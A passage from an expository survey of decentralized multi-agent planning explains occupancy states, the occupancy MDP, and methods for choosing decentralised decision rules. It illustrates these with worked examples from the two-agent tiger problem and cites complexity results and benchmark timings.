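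On the 3 × 3 grid at horizon 5, Markov policy search took 0.13 seconds, GMAA*-ICE took 4.4 and bilinear programming took 571. The methods ran on different computers, and the bilinear program was generic, so a specialised version might be ten times faster, but neither point could explain gaps this large. The comparison with GMAA*-ICE mainly shows how much it helps to know that the agents are independent, since GMAA*-ICE searches through policies that depend on whole histories.

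The researchers also tested larger teams on random variants of the recycling problem, with rewards that linked all the agents. At horizon 10, six agents took about 5,000 seconds, and ten agents took about 40,000 seconds (11 hours) on a more powerful machine. Making more of the rewards depend on the whole team hardly changed the times. The number of agents matters much more, because a state occupancy has one entry per world state. Ten agents with two local states and three actions each have 1,024 world states and 59,049 joint actions.

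### Bounds that extend to unvisited occupancies

The 2012 algorithm updates its bounds at each state occupancy separately, so visiting one does not improve the bounds at its neighbours. *Producing Efficient Error-bounded Solutions for Transition Independent Decentralized MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2013) proves that the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the state occupancy, so each update can tighten the bounds over a whole region.

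At horizon 100, the improved search cut the time from 215 to 25 seconds on the 8 × 8 grid and from 1,294 to 336 seconds on the ISR problem. The paper also reports a tenfold gain on the 3 × 3 grid, from 2,213 to 208 seconds, but this gain is less certain because the 2012 paper gave only 13 seconds for the older algorithm at the same horizon.

The follow-up also covers tasks without a fixed end, in which a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by βᵗ, for a discount factor β below 1. Distant rewards add so little that the planner can stop at a finite horizon. With β = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after 44 steps changes the total discounted reward by less than 0.1. A second new algorithm looks for a policy that repeats, so it doesn't have to store a separate value function for every step. It represents the policy as a graph in which each node holds a decision rule and points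 to the next node. For the 3 × 3 grid, it found a two-node policy with a value of 5.82 in 45 seconds. A heuristic method for general Dec-POMDPs had reached only 4.64 after 9,714 seconds. Both new algorithms handled random recycling problems with up to 14 agents.

### Radio devices that harvest energy

*Decentralized Transmission Policies for Energy Harvesting Devices* (Biason, Dey and Zorzi, 2016) applies the method to wireless sensors that draw energy from their surroundings and share one radio channel. If two sensors transmit at once, both messages are lost. A sensor's local state is its battery level, and its action is a probability of transmitting. A transmission drains only the sender's battery, and the model assumes that energy reaches each sensor independently, so the problem is a transition-independent Dec-MDP. An access point learns all the battery levels at the start, so the starting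 state is known, as the proof requires. It then computes the policies and sends each sensor its own. The state occupancy is the probability of each combination of battery levels.

The independence assumption would fail for two solar-powered devices under the same clouds. A device whose battery had charged slowly could infer that its neighbour's had too, so its history would become useful.

In a longer paper, *A Decentralized Optimization Framework for Energy Harvesting Devices*, Biason, Dey and Zorzi (2017) let the access point collect the battery levels again at random intervals. Markov policy search plans for the period between updates, and an ordinary MDP links the periods. Exact planning still required too much computation. With 19 possible transmission probabilities and batteries that hold eight units, two devices have about 19¹⁶, or 3 × 10²⁰, decision rules per step. The researchers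 therefore used approximations, such as making the transmission probability proportional to the battery level. They tested only two devices.

When energy was plentiful, the policies they found had the devices take turns almost perfectly. When it was scarce, both devices transmitted with some probability in the same slot, despite occasional collisions, because a device given its own slot might have too little charge to use it. Just after an update, the devices could still take turns if their batteries were full, since each knew that the other had energy. As that knowledge went out of date, random access became better. A well-designed policy could lose less than 15% compared with a controller that always knew every battery level.

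## The general occupancy state and the sense in which it is observed

A distribution over world states is enough for independent agents because each agent's history gives it no information about the others. Histories matter in the tiger problem and most others, so in 2013, a year after their work on independent agents, Dibangoye and colleagues extended the distribution to pairs of world states and joint histories. This distribution, called the occupancy state, works for every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP.

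### What the planner knows at step t

The planner works before the task begins, so it has no observations. It has only the model, the start distribution b₀ and the decision rules it has chosen for the earlier steps. Dibangoye and colleagues call the list (b₀, d₀, …, dₜ₋₁) the complete information state.

The remedy described earlier, making the past policy an argument of the value function, amounts to treating each such list of rules as the state of an MDP. The expected rewards along a list of T rules add up to the value of that joint policy, so the best list is an optimal joint policy. But no two sequences of rules lead to the same list. Each time the planner needs an expected reward, it also has to compute the probability of every world state and joint history from the whole list.

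The occupancy state keeps that probability distribution and drops the list:

ξₜ(s, θ) = P(sₜ = s, θₜ = θ | b₀, d₀, …, dₜ₋₁)

At step 0 all histories are empty, so ξ₀ is just b₀. At later steps each entry is a product of two factors:

ξₜ(s, θ) = P(θ | b₀, d₀, …, dₜ₋₁) · P(s | θ, b₀)

The first factor is the probability that the plan leads to θ. The second is the joint belief, which does not depend on the policy because θ already includes the actions. An occupancy state therefore contains every joint belief the team might reach, together with its probability. The joint belief lacked these probabilities in the horizon-3 tiger example, where the best rule changed although the joint belief stayed the same.

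### The tiger problem after one step

Suppose both agents listen at step 0. Each hears correctly with probability 0.85, so the probability that the tiger is on the left and both hear it there is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.36125. The full occupancy state has eight entries:

| | Both hear left | Agent 1 hears left, agent 2 right | Agent 1 hears right, agent 2 left | Both hear right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
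| **Tiger on the left** | 0.36125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.01125 |
| **Tiger on the right** | 0.01125 | 0.06375 | 0.06375 | 0.36125 |

The earlier figures for this problem all follow from the table. The first column adds up to 0.3725, and 0.36125 / 0.3725 gives the joint belief of 0.97 after two growls from the left. Agent 1 hears left in the first two columns, which add up to 0.5. The entries in those columns with the tiger on the left add up to 0.425, so agent 1's own belief is 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85. The probability that agent 2 also heard left, given that agent 1 did, is 0.3725 / 0.5 = 0.745.

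If either agent opens a door at step 0 instead, the problem resets and the growls are random. All eight entries are then 0.125, as in an example from Dibangoye and colleagues. The state occupancy is the same in both cases, with the tiger equally likely to be behind either door. It is also the same at every step under every policy, because listening leaves the tiger where it is and opening a door places it at random. A planner that tracked only the state occupancy could not distinguish a team that had listened from one that had not. Yet with two steps left, the team can expect 7.19 from the first occupancy state and only −4 from the second.

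Adding a separate distribution for the growl each agent hears would not help. Each agent hears the growl on the left half the time in both cases, so the two occupancy states differ only in how the growls and the tiger's position are correlated. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* makes the same point with two rescuers who receive noisy signals. The occupancy state has to be a single joint distribution rather than a separate belief for each agent.

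### The update and the expected reward

For the team to be in state s′ with joint history (θ, a, z) at step t + 1, three things must happen:

- The team is in some state s with joint history θ at step t. This has probability ξₜ(s, θ).
- The rule d prescribes the joint action a after θ. With a deterministic rule, this has probability 1 or 0.
- The world moves to s′ and produces the joint observation z. This has probability p(s′ | s, a) · o(z | a, s′).

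Multiplying these probabilities and summing over the old states s gives the update:

ξₜ₊₁(s′, (θ, a, z)) = Σ ξₜ(s, θ) · p(s′ | s, a) · o(z | a, s′) if a = d(θ), and 0 otherwise

The update depends on the past only through the old occupancy state. It needs no rescaling, because the planner keeps every possible observation and the new entries already add up to one. The belief update does need rescaling, since Bayes' rule keeps only the observation that the agent received. If the rules are randomised, the probability of choosing a after θ replaces the 1 or 0.

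The team's expected reward is also a sum over the entries:

R(ξ, d) = Σ ξ(s, θ) · r(s, d(θ))

If each agent opens the door opposite the growl it heard, the eight entries of the first table give the same −12.175 as the earlier calculation.

A second update shows where the two plans in the horizon-3 example differ. In the first plan, both agents listen twice. In the second, agent 2 opens the right door at the second step if its first growl came from the left. The table gives the entries in which agent 1 has heard left twice, which are 8 of the 32 entries at this step:

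| Agent 2 heard | First plan, tiger left | First plan, tiger right | Second plan, tiger left | Second plan, tiger right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Left, left** | 0.2610 | 0.0003 | 0.0466 | 0.0466 |
| **Left, right** | 0.0461 | 0.0014 | 0.0466 | 0.0466 |
| **Right, left** | 0.0461 | 0.0014 | 0.0461 | 0.0014 |
| **Right, right** | 0.0081 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 | 0.0081 |

The joint history in that example is the third row, which is identical under both plans, but the first two rows differ. Agent 1 cannot tell the four rows apart, so its belief that the tiger is on the left depends on the column totals. That belief is 0.97 under the first plan and 0.59 under the second.

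### The occupancy MDP

Together, the update and the reward define a new decision process, the occupancy MDP. It is a tuple (Δ, D, τ, R, b₀, T):

- Δ is the set of occupancy states. At step t it contains every probability distribution over pairs of a world state and a joint history of that length.
- D is the set of actions, which are the decentralised decision rules for each step.
- τ is the transition function. It turns ξ and d into the next occupancy state by the update above.
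- R is the expected reward R(ξ, d).
- b₀ is the initial state.
- T is the horizon, as in the original problem.

Bellman's equation for this process is

Vₜ(ξ) = max over d of [ R(ξ, d) + Vₜ₊₁(τ(ξ, d)) ]

with a value of zero after the last step. It differs from the POMDP equation in two ways. The POMDP equation sums over observations, each of which leads to its own next belief, while here each rule leads to exactly one next occupancy state. And a POMDP agent chooses the best action separately for each belief it might reach. The planner here must choose one rule for all the joint histories at once, and every rule available to it is decentralised. The solution therefore never requires an agent to act on something it has not seen.

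The planner recovers a joint policy, with one rule per step, from the solved equation. It starts at b₀, takes the rule that attains the maximum, computes the next occupancy state and repeats until the horizon.

In the tiger problem at horizon 2, each agent has three actions at the first step, so the planner compares nine joint rules. If both agents listen, the planner moves to the eight-entry occupancy state in the first table. It then compares 81 joint rules, because each agent has nine ways to map its two possible growls to actions. The best rule is for both to listen whatever they hear, which earns −2 and brings the total to −4. If both agents open the left door first, the team earns −15 on average and the planner moves to the uniform occupancy state. The best rule is again for both to listen, for a total of −17.

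### Why the occupancy state is sufficient

Dibangoye and colleagues prove in two parts that the planner loses nothing by replacing the list of past rules with the occupancy state.

First, the next occupancy state depends only on the current one and the chosen rule, as the derivation of the update showed. If two different lists of past rules produce the same ξₜ, adding the same rule to both produces the same ξₜ₊₁.

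The second part is that the optimal values agree. Write Wₜ(ι) for the largest expected reward the team can still collect after a list ι of past rules, and let ξ be the occupancy state that ι produces. The claim is that Wₜ(ι) = Vₜ(ξ) at every step. The proof works backwards:

1. After the last step, both values are zero.
2. Suppose the claim holds at step t + 1, and take any list ι at step t and any rule d. The expected reward of d after ι is Σ P(s, θ | ι) · r(s, d(θ)). Since P(s, θ | ι) is ξ(s, θ), this is R(ξ, d).
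3. By the first part, the longer list (ι, d) produces the occupancy state τ(ξ, d). By assumption, its value is therefore Vₜ₊₁(τ(ξ, d)).
4. The total for every rule d is thus the same whether the planner uses ι or ξ. The two problems offer the same rules, so they have the same maximum and the same best rules.

The claim at step 0 is that V₀(b₀) is the value of the best joint policy for the original Dec-POMDP, and the rules that attain the maxima form such a policy.

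*An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs (2026)* applies the same induction to games in which two players have opposed rewards and a planner chooses their rules one player at a time. Two records of past choices that produce the same occupancy state have the same expected reward at the next step and the same prospects afterwards, so the optimal value depends on the record only through the occupancy state.

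### What "fully observable" means here

In an MDP, the decision maker knows the current state whenever it has to choose. The planner in an occupancy MDP knows the state because it has calculated it, whereas a robot that knows its position on a grid usually gets it from a sensor.

The true state of the world remains hidden from both the agents and the planner. When the team carries out the plan, the tiger is behind one door and each agent hears one growl, so exactly one of the eight cases in the first table is true. Agent 1 can rule out half of them and agent 2 a different half, but the planner can rule out none. Dibangoye and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the planner sees neither the agents' actions nor their observations during execution, but knows their policies.

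Nothing that happens at run time changes the occupancy state. If the team carried out the same plan a million times, the tiger would be on the left and both agents would hear it there in about 361,250 runs. The planner's table would be the same in every run, including those in which both agents misheard. The transitions are therefore deterministic, even though the world is still random, because the table already includes every outcome with its probability.

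The agents do not need the occupancy state to act. An agent that knew the whole plan could compute the occupancy state and condition it on its own history to get a belief about the world and its teammates. But the planner already took those beliefs into account when choosing the rules, so the agent only has to look up its private history in its rule. Dibangoye and colleagues therefore describe the occupancy state as a sufficient statistic for planning only, meaning that it can replace the planner's list of past rules but not an agent's history.

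The same usage appears in work on games. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) describes the reduced game as "fully observed by the planner" and adds that neither player observes the occupancy state.

### The same process as an MDP without observations

Oliehoek and Amato (2014), in *Dec-POMDPs as Non-Observable MDPs*, describe the construction in what sound like opposite terms. They convert the Dec-POMDP into a POMDP with these components:

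- A state is a pair of a world state and a joint observation history.
- An action is a decentralised decision rule.
- The transition probabilities come from the original model. After the rule is applied, the world state changes and the history grows by one joint observation.
- The reward is that of the original problem, r(s, d(θ)).
- There is only one possible observation, called NULL, which the decision maker receives at every step whatever happens.

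The same observation arrives at every step and so carries no information, which makes this a non-observable MDP. The decision maker can still hold a belief, as in any POMDP. With no informative observation to condition on, the belief after each step is the predicted distribution over world states and histories. This distribution is the occupancy state, with observation histories in place of full private histories.

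The two descriptions agree because a POMDP is an MDP over its belief states, and the occupancy MDP is the one that results when the POMDP has no informative observations. The planner never observes the pair of world state and joint history, but it knows the exact distribution over such pairs. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs (2024)* calls this kind of planning open-loop control, because the planner settles its whole sequence of choices without feedback. The agents still react to what they observe, but the decision rules already specify those reactions.

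The non-observable reading is useful because it makes the new model a special kind of POMDP. Existing theory and algorithms for POMDPs therefore apply to it, including the result that the optimal value function is piecewise linear and convex. Oliehoek and Amato caution that the conversion, though exact, does not in itself make the problem easier. The new POMDP's states include every joint history and its actions include every decision rule, so it can be vastly larger than the original Dec-POMDP. A general conversion to a POMDP of similar size is unlikely. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that an efficient one would make PSPACE, EXP and NEXP the same class.

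The idea is older than the research on Dec-POMDPs. Oliehoek and Amato trace it to a 1973 paper by Witsenhausen on a standard form for sequential control problems. Decentralised control theorists call it the designer approach.

### What the construction assumes

The planner must know the model, because it computes the occupancy state from the start distribution and the transition and observation probabilities, and no later evidence corrects a mistake in them. If the tiger agents heard correctly only 75% of the time, the entry for "tiger on the left, both hear left" should be 0.28125, but the planner would keep using 0.36125. For this reason, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* classifies the reduction as a planning tool that needs further assumptions before it can be used for learning.

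The agents must also follow the rules that the planner chose. If agent 2 opens a door when its rule is to listen, the occupancy state no longer gives the right probabilities, and agent 1's later rules are based on a false assumption about what agent 2 has done. Agents may still respond to surprises if the response is part of a rule that the planner knows.

Finally, the planner must receive no information during the task. *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs (2023)* considers a planner that receives public observations as feedback. The next occupancy state is then random because it depends on which public observation arrives. A sufficient statistic must predict those observations as well as the reward and the next occupancy state. The same happens when agents share their observations after a delay.

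With an infinite horizon, the histories would grow without limit, so Oliehoek and Amato replace them with a finite set of internal states for each agent, which serve as its memory. The planner then tracks the distribution over world states and the agents' internal states. Planning works as before if the rules for updating the internal states are given. Otherwise, the planner must choose those rules too. An agent with three actions, two observations and five internal states then has 3 × 5² = 75 options in each internal state instead of three, because it needs one action and, for each observation, a next internal state.

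### Oliehoek's statistics

At the same 2013 conference, Oliehoek presented two closely related statistics. The first is the probability of each joint history of actions and observations. It omits the world state, which adds nothing if b₀ is known, because the planner can then compute the joint belief for each history. This statistic also covers randomised policies. The second is the probability of each pair of a world state and a joint observation history. It omits the actions, so it requires deterministic policies, under which the observations determine the actions. Oliehoek proved by backward induction that each statistic can replace the past joint policy.

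Leaving actions out of the histories matters when different past policies should lead to the same distribution. If the histories include actions, different deterministic policies produce different distributions, because the histories record what each agent did. In the tiger problem, the nine possible first rules then give nine distributions. With only observations in the histories, the same rules give two distributions, one for both agents listening and one for everything else.

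The counts that Oliehoek made with the second statistic cover six benchmarks, including the tiger and firefighting problems mentioned earlier:

| Problem | Past joint policies after 2 steps | Distinct distributions | Past joint policies after 3 steps | Distinct distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 729 | 20 | 4.78 million | 4,520 |
| Broadcast channel | 64 | 56 | about 16,000 | about 11,600 |
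| Recycling robots | 729 | 441 | 4.78 million | out of memory |
| Firefighting | 729 | 729 | 4.78 million | out of memory |
| Small grid | about 15,600 | 4,096 | 6.1 billion | out of memory |
| Hotel | about 59,000 | 4 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | out of time |

The tiger counts can be worked out by hand. Which door an agent opens does not affect the distribution, so a rule matters only through the set of private histories after which each agent listens. If either agent never listens, the problem always resets, so all such rules give the same result. After one step, each agent has two possible observation histories, and therefore three non-empty sets. That gives 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 results from each of the two earlier distributions, or 20 in total. After two steps, each agent has four histories and 15 non-empty sets, which gives 15 × 15 + 1 = 226 results from each of the 20 distributions, or 4,520 in total.

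The same calculation gives about 294 million distributions after four steps. That is far fewer than the 2.06 × 10¹⁴ past joint policies, but the number of distributions still grows doubly exponentially.

Oliehoek also tested whether merging speeds up GMAA*-ICE, the heuristic search for general Dec-POMDPs. When a partial policy leads to a distribution already reached, the modified search continues only if the new partial policy has earned more reward. With the loose MDP bound, this cut the time for the hotel problem at horizon 4 from 39.9 to 1.5 seconds. The modified search also solved horizon 5, where the unmodified one ran out of memory. With the tighter one-step-delay bound, merging helped little because the search already avoided most of the duplicates. The search still had to generate all the decision rules for the later steps, which was the main computational burden.

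Besides allowing merging, planning with distributions is useful because two distributions can be close, whereas two lists of rules are either the same or different. Oliehoek suggests that bounding the difference between two statistics might also bound the difference between their values.

### Belief states and occupancy states compared

The occupancy state plays the same role for the planner as the belief state does for a single agent, but it is much larger. A belief state has one entry per world state at every step, which makes two entries in the tiger problem. For the same problem, the occupancy state under a deterministic policy has 8 non-zero entries after one step, 32 after two and 128 after three. By the last step of a ten-step task, it has 524,288.

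| | Belief state | Occupancy state |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability distribution over** | World states | Pairs of a world state and a joint history |
| **Conditional on** | The start distribution and one history of actions and observations | The start distribution and the decision rules chosen so far |
| **Who holds it, and when** | The agent, while acting | The planner, before the task begins |
| **What it is used to choose** | One action | One decentralised decision rule for the whole team |
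| **Number of entries** | The number of world states, at every step | The number of world states times the number of joint histories, which grows exponentially with the step |
| **Transitions** | Random, because they depend on the next observation | Deterministic, given the decision rule |

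## Choosing joint actions through decentralised decision rules

In the occupancy MDP, the planner knows the current state and can compute the next one exactly, but the maximum in Bellman's equation makes each step hard. In an ordinary MDP, this maximum is taken over a short list of actions. Here, each action is a complete decentralised decision rule, which gives every agent an action for every private history it might have. The planner has to choose the whole rule at once because it plans before any agent has observed anything, and because the right action for one agent depends on what the others would do.

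### The number of rules

Under a deterministic policy, agent i has |Zⁱ|ᵗ possible private histories at step t, one for each sequence of observations. Its map picks one of |Aⁱ| actions for each history. For n agents with sets of the same size, the number of decentralised decision rules at step t is

|Aⁱ|^( n · |Zⁱ|ᵗ )

The table gives this number for the tiger problem, next to the number of maps from joint histories to joint actions that a central controller could use:

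| Step | Private histories per agent | Decentralised decision rules | Maps for a central controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| **1** | 2 | 81 | 6,561 |
| **2** | 4 | 6,561 | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |
| **3** | 8 | 43,046,721 | 1.2 × 10⁶¹ |

Each further step squares the number of decentralised rules, because it doubles the number of private histories. In the box-pushing problem, which has five observations per agent, each step raises the number to the fifth power, from 16 to about a million and then to 1.3 × 10³⁰. The number of joint policies is the product of these counts over all steps, so the last step contributes by far the largest factor.

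The ban on communication affects the occupancy MDP only by limiting this action set. At step 1, there are 6,561 maps from joint histories to joint actions, and the 81 decentralised rules are those in which each agent's action depends only on its own growl. The formulas for the next occupancy state and the expected reward would work for all 6,561. If the planner could use them all, it would find the plan of the controller that hears both growls, which has a value of 10.815 over two steps.

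The smaller set is harder to search. The controller can treat the four joint histories separately and compare nine joint actions for each, for 36 comparisons in total. At step 2 it needs only 144. The team's planner cannot treat the joint histories separately, because changing agent 1's action after a growl from the left changes the joint action in two of them, and the best change for one may be bad for the other.

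### Scoring rules in the tiger problem

Suppose both agents have listened once and one step remains. The planner scores a rule by computing its expected reward R(ξ, d) from the eight-entry occupancy state. The table breaks this sum down by joint history for three rules:

| | Both hear left | Agent 1 hears left, agent 2 right | Agent 1 hears right, agent 2 left | Both hear right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
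| **Each opens the door away from its growl** | 6.6625 | −12.75 | −12.75 | 6.6625 | −12.175 |
| **Each opens the right door after a growl from the left, and otherwise listens** | 6.6625 | −5.865 | −5.865 | −0.745 | −5.8125 |
| **Both always listen** | −0.745 | −0.255 | −0.255 | −0.745 | −2 |

The first entry is 0.36125 × 20 − 0.01125 × 50, since both agents open the right-hand door and the tiger is almost certainly on the left. The second rule has the same first entry but a smaller loss when the growls disagree. One agent then opens a door while the other listens, with the tiger equally likely to be on either side, which contributes 0.06375 × (9 − 101) = −5.865. However, the second rule lacks the first rule's gain of 6.6625 when both agents hear the tiger on the right, because both then listen.

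Always listening scores −2, the best of all 81 rules. The next best score is −4.75, for rules in which one agent always listens and the other opens a door after one of the two growls but listens after the other. Adding the −2 for listening at the first step to the best score gives −4, the optimal value that Dibangoye and colleagues report for this problem at horizon 2.

### A team decision problem at every step

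The same kind of scoring works before the last step if the planner holds the later rules fixed for the moment. Write β(s′, θ′) for the reward that the team can then expect from the next step onward, starting in world state s′ with joint history θ′. The contribution of joint action a after joint history θ is

Q(θ, a) = Σ ξ(s, θ) · [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · o(z | a, s′) · β(s′, (θ, a, z)) ]

where the outer sum runs over world states and the inner one over next states and joint observations. The planner must find

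max over d of Σ Q(θ, d(θ))

with the sum running over joint histories. To allow for different continuations, it can solve this problem for each candidate β and keep the best result.

Economists and control theorists call this a team decision problem. Each member of a team receives private information and makes one decision, and the payoff depends on everyone's information and decisions. In game theory, it is a Bayesian game with identical payoffs, where an agent's private history is its type and the occupancy state gives the probabilities of the combinations of types. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes such problems as a building block of decentralised control. It also cites an early result by Radner that some optimal policy is linear in what the agents observe if all the random quantities are Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. The finite problems in Dec-POMDP planning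 do not have this structure.

### Why the one-step problem is hard

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1982) studied a simple case that they called distributed satisficing. Two agents each receive a local observation and make a decision without communicating. A specification lists the acceptable pairs of decisions for every pair of observations. The question is whether the agents have decision rules that always meet the specification. If the team earns 0 for an acceptable pair of decisions and −1 for any other, and every pair of observations is possible, such rules exist exactly when the best expected reward is 0.

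Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, showed how the difficulty depends on the number of agents and choices. With two agents and two choices each, an algorithm can solve the problem in polynomial time. The problem becomes NP-complete if one of the two agents has a third choice, or if there are three or more agents, even with only two choices each. The general team decision problem is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

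Colouring a map with three colours shows why choosing decision rules is hard. Two agents are each told the name of a country and must each answer with a colour. Their answers must match if they were given the same country and differ if they were given neighbours. To succeed every time, they must both follow the same correct colouring of the whole map, as in the tiling puzzle behind the NEXP result, and deciding whether a map has such a colouring is NP-complete. If the two agents have only two choices each, every requirement links just two yes-or-no decisions, and fast methods can find rules that always succeed, if any exist. If none exist, finding the rules that fail least often is NP-hard even with two choices.

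An agent in the tiger problem has three actions, so the number of actions alone does not make the problem easy. The input to the one-step problem also grows, because the number of private histories doubles with every step.

### Improving one agent's rule at a time

If one agent's rule is fixed, the other's best rule is easy to find, because that agent can consider each of its private histories separately and take the action with the highest total contribution. One shortcut is therefore to improve one agent's rule at a time, as Nair and colleagues do with whole policies. The process must stop because each change raises the score and the number of rules is finite.

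It can stop in the wrong place, as the two-step example in which both agents end by opening the left door showed. The tiger problem after one growl is small enough to follow from every starting point. Each agent has nine rules, and the table gives the partner's best reply to each of them:

| One agent's rule | Partner's best reply | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Always listen** | Always listen | −2 |
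| **Open the door away from the growl after one of the two growls, and otherwise listen (2 rules)** | Always listen | −4.75 |
| **Always open the door away from the growl** | Always listen | −7.5 |
| **Always open the same door (2 rules)** | Always open that door | −15 |
| **Open the door on the growl's side after one of the two growls, and otherwise listen (2 rules)** | Always open that door | −23.5 |
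| **Always open the door on the growl's side** | The same rule | −61.175 |

If agent 2 starts with one of the four rules in the first three rows, agent 1 replies by always listening, agent 2 then does the same, and the process ends at a value of −2. If agent 2 starts with one of the four rules in the next two rows, the process ends with both agents always opening the same door, for a value of −15.

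In the last row, both agents open the door where they heard the tiger, and neither can improve the score alone. An agent that has heard a growl from the left expects its partner to have heard the same and to open the left door. Opening that door too risks −50, but opening the other door would probably score −100, and listening −101. To do better, the agents have to change their rules together. Starting again from several random rules makes a bad result less likely, but it doesn't prove that the planner has found the best rules.

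### Searching all the rules

The simplest reliable method is to list every decentralised decision rule, score each one and keep the best. This works well when there are few rules. For two recycling robots that each need only their current local state, Dibangoye and colleagues solved horizon 1,000 in 1.4 seconds by enumeration and in 5.4 seconds by constraint optimisation, which has some overhead. On their larger problems, enumeration ran out of memory.

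Constraint optimisation looks for the best assignment of values to a set of variables. The rule-choice problem fits this form as follows:

- There is one variable for each agent and private history.
- The domain of a variable, meaning the set of values it can take, is the agent's set of actions.
- There is one soft constraint for each joint history. It links the variables for the private histories in θ and gives each joint action a the score Q(θ, a).
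- The objective is to maximise the sum of the scores.

The constraints are "soft" because they score combinations of values instead of forbidding them. An assignment of values to all the variables is a decentralised decision rule. Agent 1's variable for a growl from the left appears in two constraints but has only one value, so agent 1 cannot act differently depending on what agent 2 heard.

After one growl, the tiger problem has four variables with three values each, and four soft constraints with nine scores each. A solver can use the constraints to rule out many assignments together. The highest scores in the four constraints add up to 12.815. That is the value of the last step for the controller that hears everything, and no rule can exceed it. Suppose the solver has already scored "always listen" at −2 and now considers having agent 1 open the left door after a growl from the left. The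 highest scores that remain possible are:

- −17.8375 if both hear left
- −1.9125 if agent 1 hears left and agent 2 hears right
- −0.255 if agent 1 hears right and agent 2 hears left
- 6.6625 if both hear right

These add up to −13.3425, so the solver can discard all 27 rules that contain this choice without scoring them. Applying the same test to the other three variables leaves 16 of the 81 rules.

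The version that Dibangoye and colleagues used for independent agents has one variable for each agent and local state, and one soft constraint for each world state. The scores in these constraints are too optimistic because they are computed as if the world state will be visible from the next step on. For each rule that the search has already tried at the current state occupancy, another soft constraint corrects the score to the tighter bound that the search has since found. Earlier constraint-based planners for general Dec-POMDPs assigned whole later policies to observations and planned from central belief states. They returned only locally optimal policies, because a central belief state is not a sufficient statistic for a team.

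In their 2013 paper on general Dec-POMDPs, Dibangoye and colleagues compared enumeration with constraint optimisation for choosing a decision rule within the same search algorithm. On the tiger problem at horizon 4, the search took 9,164 seconds with enumeration and 2.66 seconds with constraint optimisation. On box pushing at horizon 3, it took 2,026 and 0.64 seconds. Both versions kept full histories, so the speedup did not come from compressing them.

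Integer programming expresses the same choice through equations. For each agent i, private history and action, a variable xⁱ(θⁱ, aⁱ) equals 1 if the rule prescribes that action and 0 otherwise. For each joint history and joint action, another variable y(θ, a) indicates whether the team takes a after θ. The program maximises Σ Q(θ, a) · y(θ, a) under two conditions:

- For each private history, the x variables add up to 1, so the agent takes exactly one action.
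- For each joint history θ, agent i and action aⁱ, the y variables of all joint actions containing aⁱ add up to xⁱ(θⁱ, aⁱ).

The second condition makes the joint actions consistent with the private rules. Without the x variables, the program could choose a separate joint action for each joint history, as a central controller would. A solver usually begins by letting the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an upper bound that it can compute quickly. It then fixes variables at 0 or 1 and uses the bounds to discard alternatives.

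At step 3 of the tiger problem, this program has 48 x variables and 576 y variables, whereas a list of rules would have 43 million entries. Solving the program can still take time exponential in the number of variables, and constraint optimisation has the same worst case. Both methods also handle all the agents' choices together, which takes much more computation in large teams. With five agents, the tiger problem has 59,049 joint rules after one growl, 3.5 billion after two and 1.2 × 10¹⁹ after three.

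### Planning for one agent at a time

Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, separate the order in which the planner chooses from the order in which the agents act. The agents still act simultaneously, but the planner chooses their rules one after another. For two agents, the starting point is the identity

max over (d¹, d²) of Q(ξ, d¹, d²) = max over d¹ of [ max over d² of Q(ξ, d¹, d²) ]

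where Q(ξ, d¹, d²) is the expected reward of the joint rule plus the best value from the next occupancy state onward. The same holds for any number of agents in any order.

The nested maximum avoids the shortcut's local optima because it evaluates each of agent 1's rules with agent 2's best reply to that rule, rather than with agent 2's current rule. In the table of best replies, the planner would compare the values in the last column and choose −2, rejecting alternatives such as the −15 for always opening the same door.

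To turn the identity into a planning method, Peralez and colleagues divide each step into n smaller ones and choose one agent's decision rule in each. The world state does not change, and the team receives no observations or reward, until the last agent has its rule. The planner tracks earlier choices by adding the agents' pending actions to the world state, so its statistic is a probability distribution over world states, pending actions and joint histories.

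Take the tiger problem after both agents have listened, and suppose the planner first decides that agent 1 will open the right door after a growl from the left and otherwise listen. The entry of 0.36125 for "tiger on the left, both hear left" becomes an entry for "tiger on the left, agent 1 about to open the right door, both hear left", with the same probability. The other seven entries change in the same way. Agent 2 never sees agent 1's pending action. Only the planner uses it, to work out what each of agent 2's actions would contribute:

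| | Agent 2 listens | Agent 2 opens the left door | Agent 2 opens the right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2 hears left** | 1.86 | −43.115 | 0.7975 |
| **Agent 2 hears right** | −6.61 | −10.635 | −38.2975 |

The planner can take the best entry in each row separately, so agent 2 always listens and the total is −4.75. The planner computes six sums instead of scoring nine rules. At step 4, when agent 2 has 16 private histories, it would compute 48 sums instead of scoring 43 million rules.

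Solving the longer problem still gives an optimal joint policy because it has the same solutions as the original. Every sequence of individual rules corresponds to one joint policy and vice versa, since the intermediate steps give the agents no new information. The team receives the full reward once the last agent in each round has chosen, so corresponding policies have the same value. Peralez and colleagues prove that the enlarged statistic is sufficient, using the same backward induction as for the ordinary occupancy state. The drawback is that the horizon grows from T to n · T, so a ten-step task for five agents becomes a sequence of 50 choices.

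### What becomes polynomial

The gain is in the backup, which applies Bellman's equation once at a single state to improve the estimate of its value. Suppose the planner represents its estimate for the next choice as the maximum of a finite set of linear functions, each a weighted sum of the statistic's entries. For each function, it can pick the current agent's action separately for every private history, as in the last table, and it then keeps the function that gives the highest total. Peralez and colleagues show that this takes time polynomial in the size of the statistic and the number of functions. When the planner chooses for all agents at once, it may have to examine every joint rule, so the worst-case time is doubly exponential in the step number.

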